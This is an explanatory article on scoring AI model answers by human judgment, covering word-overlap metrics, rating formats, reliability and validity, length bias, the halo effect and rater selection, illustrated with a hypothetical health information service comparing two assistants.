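# Scoring AI model outputs with multidimensional human judgment and preference prediction

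## What it means to score an answer by human judgment

Human evaluation of AI answers means having people judge the text an AI system writes and turning their judgments into scores. It applies mostly to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, which write a new answer to each question. Companies and researchers use the scores to choose between systems, to track a system across versions, and as training data. Human judging is slow and expensive, so developers also train models to predict human judgments, which lets them score far more answers than people could read.

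### Why there is no answer key

A program can score a multiple-choice exam without human judges by comparing each chosen letter with the key. An open question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" has many good answers that differ in wording and emphasis, and many bad answers that look similar to the good ones.

A long-standing automatic method scores an answer by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this type, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come between them. Precision (P) is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which ranges from 0 to 1.

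In an invented example, the reference answer is "Ask your pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." An answer that replaces "raise" with "lower" is wrong, but it scores 0.9 because it shares nine of the ten words. "Avoid it until a professional has checked, since anti-inflammatory painkillers may push readings up" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, even though it is sound advice.

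Real texts show the same problem in a milder form. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) gave each of their questions about novels two reference answers, which two language models wrote independently and a third graded as correct. ROUGE-L was only 0.20 between the two references and 0.16 between the references and the tested system's answers, so it barely distinguished an answer of unknown quality from a second correct one.

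In medicine, *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with experts' overall ratings of answers to three sets of English patient questions. ROUGE-L correlated with the ratings at 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. General language models from 2024, prompted to grade the same answers, did better, at 0.34 to 0.43, but were still far from able to replace the experts.

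Comparing answers with a reference works better for ranking many systems than for grading one answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patient cases about hospital stays, and medical students rated them. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning rather than exact wording, ranked the systems in an order fairly close to the human ranking on whether they answered the question (Kendall's tau was 0.56, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones). This result depended on reference answers written by clinicians. When sentences from the patient's notes were the reference instead, the correlation was negative.

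### Ways of judging, and who or what does it

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes several ways to collect judgments. A rater, or person who judges model outputs, can score one answer on a scale. For example, a volunteer might give an answer about ibuprofen 4 out of 5 for clarity. These scores are easy to average, but one rater's 4 may mean the same as another's 3.

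In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or sometimes can declare a tie. For example, a nurse might read two answers about ibuprofen and prefer the second. Comparison suits people who struggle to use a scale consistently, but it doesn't show whether either answer was good.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points or described levels for each. For example, a pharmacist might give an answer one point if it mentions raised blood pressure and another if it tells the patient whom to ask. Rubrics take work to write, but they let a rater look for specific things in the text instead of relying on a vague impression.

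Judgments can come from people, reward models or LLM judges. For instance, three nurses might read the same answer and each give it a mark. Reward models and LLM judges are both preference predictors, meaning models used to predict which answer humans would prefer. A reward model learns from human judgments and then gives each new answer a number, such as 1.8 for one answer about ibuprofen and 0.6 for another (invented values). An LLM judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. For example, given a question, two answers and a request to name the more accurate one, it might output "the second".

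The right judge depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends domain experts for clinical safety, since a layperson may miss a dangerous omission in an answer that seems coherent and reassuring. Ordinary users may be better judges of satisfaction or practical helpfulness.

### Dimension, reliability and validity

A dimension is one named quality on which raters judge an answer, such as truthfulness. Even a simple dimension needs a definition. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, describe five levels of verbosity relative to what the question calls for, so equally long answers to different questions can get different verbosity ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose.

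Reliability is how far repeated judgments of the same answers give the same result. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects the two ideas to two kinds of measurement error, which a simple equation can separate:

score = quality + systematic error + random error

Random error varies from one judgment to the next and lowers reliability, while systematic error shifts scores in the same direction each time and lowers validity. If random errors are independent, averaging over *n* raters divides their typical size by √*n*, but it doesn't reduce a systematic error that all the raters share.

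*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns that raters can confuse fluency with truth. Suppose an answer deserves 3 out of 5 for truthfulness, but raters add half a point because it reads smoothly. The average score from a hundred raters will have a much narrower margin of error than the average from ten, but it will still be close to 3.5 instead of 3.

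Agreement among judges does not establish that their ratings are valid. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers tend to assume reliable ratings are valid, partly because reliability is much easier to measure. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and human raters assessed the same 50 responses from medical AI. All four LLM judges rated more responses as appropriate than the stricter clinician did. The sample is small, but it shows why agreement within a panel of judges cannot replace a comparison with clinicians.

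Validity also depends on the claim someone wants to make. User satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful people find an answer without being a valid measure of whether it is correct.

### Raters who prefer longer answers

A score can be reliable without being valid. If raters always pick the longer of two answers, they will agree with each other on every pair and vote the same way a month later, so their votes are perfectly reliable. But if the longer answer is more accurate in only half the pairs, their votes identify the more accurate answer no better than a coin flip would.

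Real raters are less extreme. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, some correct and some with deliberate errors, at about 100 or 50 words. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Raters compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers computed Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a score. Based on crowd workers' choices, long answers with several major factual errors had a higher rating (1025) than short correct ones (970). The preference was modest, since a 55-point lead means an expected score of about 58% in a direct comparison, with ties counting half.

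Expert raters reversed the order, with scores of 892 for the long flawed answers and 1029 for the short correct ones, although they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the crowd's scores were not a valid measure of correctness, but it does not show that they were reliable. Kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) was 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, which does not measure how consistent the crowd workers were with one another.

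An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of length. In it, 179 lay participants saw answers from older models with a long explanation, a short one or none. Longer explanations made participants more confident that the answer was right but didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probability that a participant gave a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

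Even an expert's preference often does not show which answer is safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied clinicians who chose between two answers and also scored both on a rubric. The preferred answers were generally longer. Across 5,162 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases, and lower in 4.0%. Many of the equal scores may simply mean that both answers were safe, so the 46.0% is not a count of mistakes.

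Longer answers can also be better. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that evaluators often found AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and that the AI answers tended to be longer. To separate the effect of length from that of content, *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded some answers with filler and cut others short. A judge that rewards only length will choose the padded answer, while one that responds to content will choose the complete answer over the truncated one and show no preference for padding. Three of the five LLM judges leaned towards padded answers, even though they chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A Claude model leaned slightly against padding. An evaluator could test human raters with the same pairs.

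Such a test is worth running on each new group of judges because the preference for longer answers varies. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people slightly preferred longer answers, a little more than LLM judges did, while *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no such preference in its human feedback. Reward models differ even in the direction of the preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on mathematics. An older one picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise, while the other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

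### From translation ratings to public voting

Human scoring of machine-written text began with machine translation, where evaluation has been central since the 1950s, as Yim and colleagues note. Researchers asked people how much of the meaning a translation kept and how well it read. BLEU, a word-overlap measure introduced in 2002, was a cheaper check. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), researchers developed almost all such measures for translation and later applied them to other tasks. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) explains that they suit dialogue badly because many valid replies to a remark share few or no words with the reference reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that BLEU agreed less with human judgment after the researchers removed punctuation and common function words, which suggests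 that the agreement rested partly on features with little bearing on meaning. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human ratings, at −0.88 and −0.80.

Human comparisons then came to be used as training data too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model on them, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Public voting sites followed in 2023 with Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed assistants and voted for the better answer, and the operators ranked the assistants by these votes. In July of that year, Wu and Aji asked whether the people and models making such judgments were qualified to do so. Some later platforms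 restrict who may vote and also collect more detailed judgments. MOOVE, the source of the data that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, collects both choices and rubric scores from more than 700 clinicians.

### A health information service with two assistants

Suppose a health information service wants an AI assistant to answer patients' questions on its website. It must choose between two candidates, A and B. Both answer the same 300 questions that patients have sent in, which makes 600 answers. The service has a small budget for clinicians and a larger one for lay raters.

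If three raters score each answer on three dimensions, the service needs 5,400 judgments. That is far fewer than the 25,200 that Soni and Demner-Fushman collected, but more than the service's clinicians can supply. Lay raters could judge all the answers, but if one assistant writes longer answers, they may favor it for length and miss a wrong dose. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests a compromise in which experts label roughly 50 to 100 items, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate and correct the error in a much larger set of cheaper ratings. For medical advice, the review still recommends experts with rubrics as the main judges, with automated scoring in support.

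The service must first define the dimensions, because raters who don't know what "better" means will each use their own definition. It then collects ratings and votes, checks how far the raters agree, and computes scores. For the votes, it uses a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry, which turns wins and losses into one number per assistant. Once it has enough judgments, it can train a preference predictor, which it must test on human votes held out from training before using it alongside the raters. Truthfulness, reasoning quality, safety and completeness need closer checks than an overall vote provides. For safety and completeness, the fault may be a missing warning. If a developer later tunes A or B to the service's score, the score may keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Finally, the service must work out what conclusions the scores support, including whether they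 justify choosing one assistant over the other.

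## Choosing and defining the dimensions

Before anyone rates an answer from A or B, the health information service has to decide which dimensions to rate. It can start from the values it wants an assistant to have, the checks professionals already make on similar work, or records of which answers people chose.

### Starting from stated values

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The list is short, applies to any topic and is easy to explain to the public. In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between answers, in which HH stands for "helpful and harmless". Other lists mix values with properties of the text. For example, Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset includes scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

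When the dimensions are broad values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, raters have to settle conflicts between them for themselves. An answer that only tells a patient to ask a doctor about ibuprofen is harmless, but it may not help. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of being preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset by 14 percentage points, after adjusting for length. Deflecting can be unhelpful, but honesty includes admitting uncertainty, and a model trained on these choices may learn never to do so.

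### Starting from professional practice

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) turned clinicians' existing ideas about good and bad medical advice into twelve rating axes for testing Med-PaLM, Google's medical language model. Six axes cover evidence of correct and incorrect comprehension, recall of knowledge, and reasoning. Correct and incorrect instances are rated separately because one long answer can contain both. The other six axes cover agreement with scientific consensus, the extent of harm, the likelihood of harm, content that should not be there, missing content, and bias. Five laypeople separately judged whether each answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was.

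The preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Singhal and colleagues chose the axes. They began with published approaches and added items after focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Three clinicians then tried the questions on a small sample from each dataset, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' approaches converged. This is good evidence that clinicians could use the form, but not that it measures twelve different things. The team lists dimensionality and test–retest reliability among the matters for later research.

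Bolton, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later reported, in *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA*, that the physicians they worked with thought twelve dimensions were too many. They described comprehension, recall and reasoning as "highly correlated" because a model needs all three to answer at all. They also objected to yes-or-no questions, which give the same result for an answer with one small error as for one full of errors. The team reduced the list to six dimensions, each with five described levels: completeness, freedom from error, appropriateness, extent of harm, likelihood of harm, and bias.

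A dimension can still be defined inconsistently after careful revision. Bolton and colleagues define appropriateness as freedom from extraneous content, but the levels describe whether the answer interprets the question properly and states its assumptions. Two raters could both follow the instructions and score the same answer differently if one relied on the definition and the other on the levels.

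QUEST is a broader catalogue for health care. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted what the studies measured into 17 dimensions under five headings, covering the information itself, the reasoning behind it, the style of the answer, its possible harms and the user's trust in it. The catalogue is useful for spotting dimensions a team might have missed, such as currency (whether the information is up to date) or consistency between answers to similar questions.

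QUEST works less well as a ready-made scoring form because its dimensions overlap. A missing warning lowers comprehensiveness, but QUEST also lists omission as a concept related to accuracy, and its definition of falsification includes leaving out critical details. A service that scored all 17 dimensions could penalize the same missing warning three times.

Researchers still use schemes of this kind. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors in Rwanda scored 506 question–answer pairs with an adaptation of the framework used to evaluate Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM.

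### Marking errors one by one

Reviewers in professional translation traditionally mark each error instead of giving an overall grade. European research projects developed a general framework for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it as follows.

1. The rater reads a segment, usually a sentence or two, in the context of the whole document and highlights each error, up to a maximum of five. For an omission, the rater highlights the missing passage in the source text.
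2. The rater gives each error a category, such as accuracy/mistranslation, accuracy/omission, fluency/grammar or terminology.
3. The rater gives it a severity. Major errors are actual translation or grammatical errors, minor ones are smaller imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste.
4. A program adds up the penalties: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for a neutral remark. A segment too garbled to analyze gets 25, the same as five major errors.
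5. The program averages the totals from all the raters. A perfect segment scores 0.

In an invented example, a translated leaflet has "ibuprofen can lower blood pressure" where the original has "raise". One rater marks this as a major mistranslation (5 points), an awkward phrase as a minor error (1 point) and a misplaced comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. If two other raters give totals of 5 and 6, the segment's score is the average, 5.7.

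Freitag and colleagues chose their weights after testing several options. They resampled the test segments 10,000 times and counted how often all ten competitors ranked in the same order as in the full data. The chosen weights reproduced that order in 39% of draws for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. Some other weights did better for one language pair, but the chosen weights had the best combined stability and also matched the order that professional translators produced on a simple scale.

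The researchers applied MQM to translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition. The official ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. Professional translators using MQM put every human translation ahead of every machine translation. One human Chinese–English translation ranked last of nine in the official ratings but second of ten with MQM.

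The new ratings differed in two ways: the raters were professionals, and they marked errors. To separate these effects, Freitag and colleagues had other professionals and crowd workers rate the translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' ranking mostly matched the MQM ranking, with human translations on top, but the crowd ranked the same human Chinese–English translation seventh. So the ranking seems to have changed mainly because of who did the rating. This comparison is also better evidence against the crowd's ranking than that ranking's low correlation with MQM, which is evidence against it only if MQM is right.

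Marking errors made the professionals more consistent. Average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.58 with MQM and 0.30 with the plain scale on English to German, and 0.41 with MQM and 0.17 with the plain scale on Chinese to English. MQM cost three times as much as the plain scale. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the plain scale was enough for ranking competitors, and that MQM was more useful when two systems were close.

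MQM also shows where a system is weak. The English–German system eTranslation ranked fourth for fluency but seventh for accuracy, which gives its developers a better idea of what to fix than a single overall score would.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents an error taxonomy for AI-written medical summaries. Raters can identify omissions in a summary by checking it against the source text, as they can with a translation. For an answer to a patient's question, someone first has to list what the answer should contain, because there is no source text to check it against.

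### Starting from what raters rewarded

The third approach starts with existing choices between answers and identifies the qualities that predict them. Movva and colleagues did this in three steps.

The researchers first represented each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represented each difference using a few of 32 features, typically about four. Next, they gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong and had it describe the feature in plain words, such as "uses emojis". They kept a description only if it matched the feature's values on other pairs.

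Finally, they estimated how each feature related to people's choices:

probability that A wins = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here *z* is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how the feature relates to winning for a given length difference.

The first two steps need no votes and show what a dataset could reveal about preferences. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. If both answers in every comparison recommend seeing a pharmacist, the votes can't show whether patients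 value that advice.

The third step showed that people prefer different things in different settings. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, and refusing lowered it by 31, though many of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. Jokes made people more likely to prefer an answer on Reddit but less likely to prefer it in HH-RLHF.

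A short list of features can explain much of what people prefer. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that response A won than to a random pair that A lost. Their features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* likewise reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in each of six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also derives written principles from people's choices, but by prompting language models. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

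These methods describe what people chose, which may not be what a service should reward. The descriptions can also mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, apparently because sustainability had little to do with the prompts rather than because raters opposed it. A bigger limitation for health advice is that truthfulness had little chance of appearing on Movva and colleagues' list. They removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The service can use this approach to check whether its raters reward something it didn't intend, but it needs to take the dimensions themselves from professional practice.

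### Working definitions of four dimensions

The table defines the four dimensions that the service will use. The wording for safety and completeness loosely follows Bolton and colleagues' scales.

| Dimension | Unit judged | What the rater must know | Sample wording for a low score | Sample wording for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthfulness:** whether the factual claims are correct | Claim | The current evidence, or where to check it | "A false claim could change what the patient does." | "Every claim agrees with current evidence, and the answer admits uncertainty where it exists." |
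| **Safety:** whether acting on the answer could cause harm | Whole response, or an action it recommends | Who may read it, what they may do next, and how likely and severe the harm is | "A patient who follows this advice could suffer serious injury." | "Following this advice is very unlikely to cause harm." |
| **Reasoning quality:** whether the conclusions follow from the reasons given | Step | How facts of this kind support or rule out a conclusion | "The advice contradicts its own reasons or depends on a step that doesn't follow." | "Each step follows, and together they support the advice." |
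| **Completeness:** whether the answer contains what the question requires | Required item | What a competent professional would include, preferably from a list written beforehand | "The answer leaves out most of the required items." | "The answer covers every required item, including when to seek urgent help." |

Dimensions are easier to keep separate when raters judge a different part of the answer for each one. Suppose an answer reads, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. Shops sell it without a prescription. So you can take it with your tablets." The first two sentences are true in many countries, but the third doesn't follow from them, and acting on it could harm some patients. The instructions could avoid counting the same fault twice by limiting truthfulness to facts that a rater can look up, and having raters judge the conclusion under reasoning quality and the advice under safety.

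Similarly, a missing warning should always lower the completeness score, but it should lower the safety score only if a patient could be harmed without it. Some faults will still count twice, which is reasonable if the service has decided that they should.

The levels of each dimension's scale need as much thought as its name. On Bolton and colleagues' scale for freedom from error, an answer with one medical error scores 4 out of 5, and an answer with four or more scores 1. An answer with a single fatal dosing error therefore scores higher than one with four trivial slips. Long answers also have more room for errors. Weighting errors by severity, as MQM does, addresses the first problem, and reporting errors per claim as well as per answer helps with the second.

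### The halo effect

Even when the dimensions are well defined, raters may not score them separately. A rater's overall impression of an answer can influence the score on each dimension, which is called the halo effect. For example, a rater who finds an answer warm and well organized may give it 5 for truthfulness without checking the dose it recommends. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in a 1920 study of how army officers rated their men.

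Dimensions can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. A model with better information about ibuprofen will probably make fewer false claims and omit fewer warnings. The overlap that Bolton and colleagues' physicians noticed between comprehension, recall and reasoning may have been real, a halo effect, or both.

An experiment can test whether raters' general opinion of an answer affects their scores on individual dimensions. The experimenter could replace the correct dose in a good medical answer with a dangerous one and change nothing else. Truthfulness and safety scores should fall. If completeness scores fall too, the raters' general opinion is probably affecting them. The experimenter could also improve an answer's layout without changing its content and check whether truthfulness scores rise.

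*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends having raters score different dimensions in separate passes. A rater might score a whole batch for truthfulness, then go back and score it for completeness. This makes it harder to carry a score over from one dimension to the next, but the rater has to read each answer again and may still remember their first impression.

### Testing whether two dimensions are distinct

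To see whether truthfulness and completeness are really different, the service can calculate the correlation between their scores across many answers. Random error makes this correlation too low, because it adds to the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what they share. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

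Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two scales have an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing 0.60 by the square root of 0.70 × 0.65, which is about 0.675, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.89, so the two scales measure nearly the same thing. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be only 0.63, and the dimensions would be fairly distinct.

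The formula assumes that the errors on the two scales are independent, and a halo violates that assumption. If a rater's overall liking for an answer inflates both scores, the observed correlation is too high, and the correction makes it higher still. One remedy is to correlate one rater's truthfulness scores with a different rater's completeness scores, since the two raters don't share a personal impression of the answer. If that correlation were 0.35 in the invented example, the corrected value would be 0.52, and the service would have a reason to keep both dimensions. The reliabilities in the formula must then measure how consistently different raters score the same answers. This remedy would not remove a halo that most raters share, such as a liking for polished prose.

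Correlation across most answers can also hide an important difference between two qualities in a particular system. Freitag and colleagues report that earlier researchers found fluency ratings closely tracked ratings of adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation keeps. WMT's official ratings have focused on adequacy since 2017. Yet in a later evaluation based on marked errors, eTranslation ranked three places higher for fluency than for accuracy.

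Another test is whether a change to a system moves one dimension and not the other. When Singhal and colleagues compared Med-PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the general model it was built on, the share of answers that omitted important information fell from 47.6% to 15.3%. The share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%, though with 140 questions a rise that small could easily be chance. Still, if both ratings had measured the same quality, incorrect content should have fallen sharply too. The researchers suggest that the extra training taught the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes.

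By the same standard, the evidence for separating comprehension, recall and reasoning is weaker. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with answers by other physicians and preferred the model's by a wide margin on all three dimensions. For reasoning, they preferred the model's answer in 73.0% of comparisons and the physician's in 8.4%. The dimensions differed mainly in how often the physicians judged the answers tied, which was about a third of the time for comprehension and about a tenth for recall.

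### Many narrow dimensions or a few broad ones

Narrow dimensions are better for identifying specific weaknesses. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, reviewers scored clinicians and language models in 11 domains. The clinicians' answers averaged 4.86 for avoiding demographic bias, close to the maximum, but 2.86 for following medical guidelines and 2.76 for accuracy and expert-level knowledge. An overall average would have hidden these differences. But the models scored similarly to one another in every domain, so the separate scores were less useful for choosing between them.

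Bolton and colleagues found something similar with four small models. Completeness separated the best model from the other three, but the two harm dimensions and bias showed no significant differences, and every model averaged above 4.9 out of 5 for bias. A service might still keep a harm dimension whose scores almost never change, because it can catch the rare dangerous answer, but it would be harder to justify keeping a clarity dimension for that reason.

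With three raters and 600 answers, each extra dimension adds 1,800 judgments. The service needs 7,200 for its four dimensions, compared with 21,600 for Med-PaLM's twelve clinician axes and 30,600 for all 17 in QUEST. The Rwandan study paid its doctors about $9.17 for each question–answer pair. At that rate, having three doctors rate every answer would cost about $16,500, and clinicians elsewhere may charge much more. Tam and colleagues found that studies with non-expert raters generally used more raters and fewer dimensions than those with experts, which suggests that researchers already trade one for the other.

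Asking for more judgments can also make each one worse. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that a protocol may produce unreliable data if it demands too many judgments at once. A tired rater is likely to fall back on an overall impression, in which case 17 ratings would provide much less information than 17 separate judgments.

Long forms create problems in the analysis too. If the service tests A against B on 17 independent dimensions at the 5% significance level, it has a 58% chance of finding at least one "difference" even when the two are equally good. With four dimensions, the chance is about 19%. Overlap between dimensions lowers these chances but distorts any average across them. If comprehension, recall and reasoning mostly measure one quality, averaging all three with safety gives that quality three times the weight of safety.

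Four dimensions with clear levels are probably enough to choose between A and B, provided a pilot shows that raters can tell the dimensions apart. If the chosen assistant then does badly on completeness, clinicians can mark each missing item in a sample of its answers, as MQM raters do with translation errors. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, goes further by giving each conversation its own list of criteria.

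## Collecting ratings and measuring agreement

The health information service has four dimensions to rate and 600 answers from its two assistants. It still has to decide who will rate the answers, how they will record their judgments and what they will see on screen. Each choice can change the scores, so the service should test its choices on a few answers before paying for thousands of ratings.

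### Scales, comparisons, best-worst choices and rubrics

A numerical scale records how much better one answer is than another. If one rater gives two answers 90 and 30 and another gives them 62 and 60, a vote would record only that both raters preferred the first answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that participants would not adjust later scores to match earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues preferred a scale partly because researchers can turn scores into a ranking but not the reverse.

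Slider ratings are noisy. Placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, and people use the scale differently. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models, they converted the scores into wins and losses and treated nearly equal scores as ties.

Prolific chose pairwise comparison for *HUMAINE*, a large public comparison of assistants, because it considers the format more reliable than scoring from 1 to 5. Covering every pair takes many comparisons when there are many assistants, since *n* assistants form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 378 pairs for 28 assistants.

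Best-worst choice yields more information per decision. The rater sees several answers, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the answers are W, X, Y and Z, and the rater picks W as best and Z as worst, those choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except X and Y. The format needs at least three answers, so it has no advantage for a service comparing two assistants.

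Rubrics often improve reliability, according to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, but raters can only report what the criteria allow. If a criterion offers only yes and no, raters can't mark an answer as partly right.

### Does the format change the result?

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. Four rank models, and the other two, interviews and written comments, helped the researchers understand how raters reached their decisions.

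The team gave four models a short text from the institute's intranet and asked them why the institute conducts listening tests. From each model's 20 answers, they kept one good and one bad answer, eight in total. Twenty people then judged these answers for honesty and comprehensibility, five per ranking method.

| Method | What the rater did | Average time | Overall order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scored each text on a five-point scale | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
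| Agreement with criteria | Answered yes, no or "I don't know" for each criterion | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst choice | Picked the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Pairwise comparison | Compared all 28 pairs of texts | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral |

GPT-4 ranked first with every method. In the overall order, only Llama 2 and Luminous swapped places between methods. The ranks below GPT-4 varied more on the separate scales, and Llama 2 came last for comprehensibility in the pairwise comparisons.

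This is weak evidence that the format changes the ranking. A different group of five people used each method, so the change could have come from the raters, and Popp and colleagues consider five too few for meaningful comparisons between models. The result is also weak evidence that the winner doesn't depend on the format, because the team deliberately chose models of very different quality. Two assistants on a service's shortlist are probably closer in quality than GPT-4 was to its rivals.

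The choice of texts also affected the result. The best texts from other models generally beat both of GPT-4's, but their worst texts were much worse. GPT-4 won on average because it was consistent, so a test that used only good texts might have had a different winner.

Popp and colleagues estimated that a proper comparison of the four models would need 32 raters and cost €169 with direct rating, but 299 raters and €3,673 with pairwise comparison. These estimates are very rough because they are based on differences measured with five raters per method. They don't apply to the health service, which has only one pair of answers per question. The service can reasonably use rubrics for its four dimensions and a pairwise vote for overall preference.

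### Experts, annotators, crowd workers and users

Experts notice problems that other raters miss. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. 123 raters in the US each judged every conversation, and a trust-and-safety expert also labeled each one. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

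A company that relied on this crowd would have passed many conversations that its experts would have stopped. Some of this gap may come from differences between company policy and public opinion rather than from the experts' greater knowledge, because they worked in-house and wrote the guidelines for safety ratings.

Trained annotators judge AI answers regularly and learn a set of guidelines. They cost less than experts and apply the guidelines more consistently than newcomers, but they usually can't tell when the guidelines have missed a medical problem. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for a single task, are quick to find and can come from many backgrounds, but their ratings need more checking.

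Unlike hired raters, users know what they wanted to find out. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a data company, collects users' judgments. On fewer than 5% of voice prompts, people using its chat platform get two answers and choose between them. The rest of the conversation goes on as usual. Their choices may still reflect satisfaction more than correctness.

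*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that disagreement among experts can be more informative than agreement among people who can't see the relevant distinctions. For the health service, clinicians should therefore rate safety and truthfulness, even if they sometimes disagree. Trained annotators could check completeness once clinicians have listed what each answer should contain. Patients and other lay raters could give the overall votes.

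The service also has to decide which patients to recruit. In PRISM, whose ratings date from late 2023, one model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings. A vote by 100 visitors to the service's website might therefore reflect who happened to visit that week.

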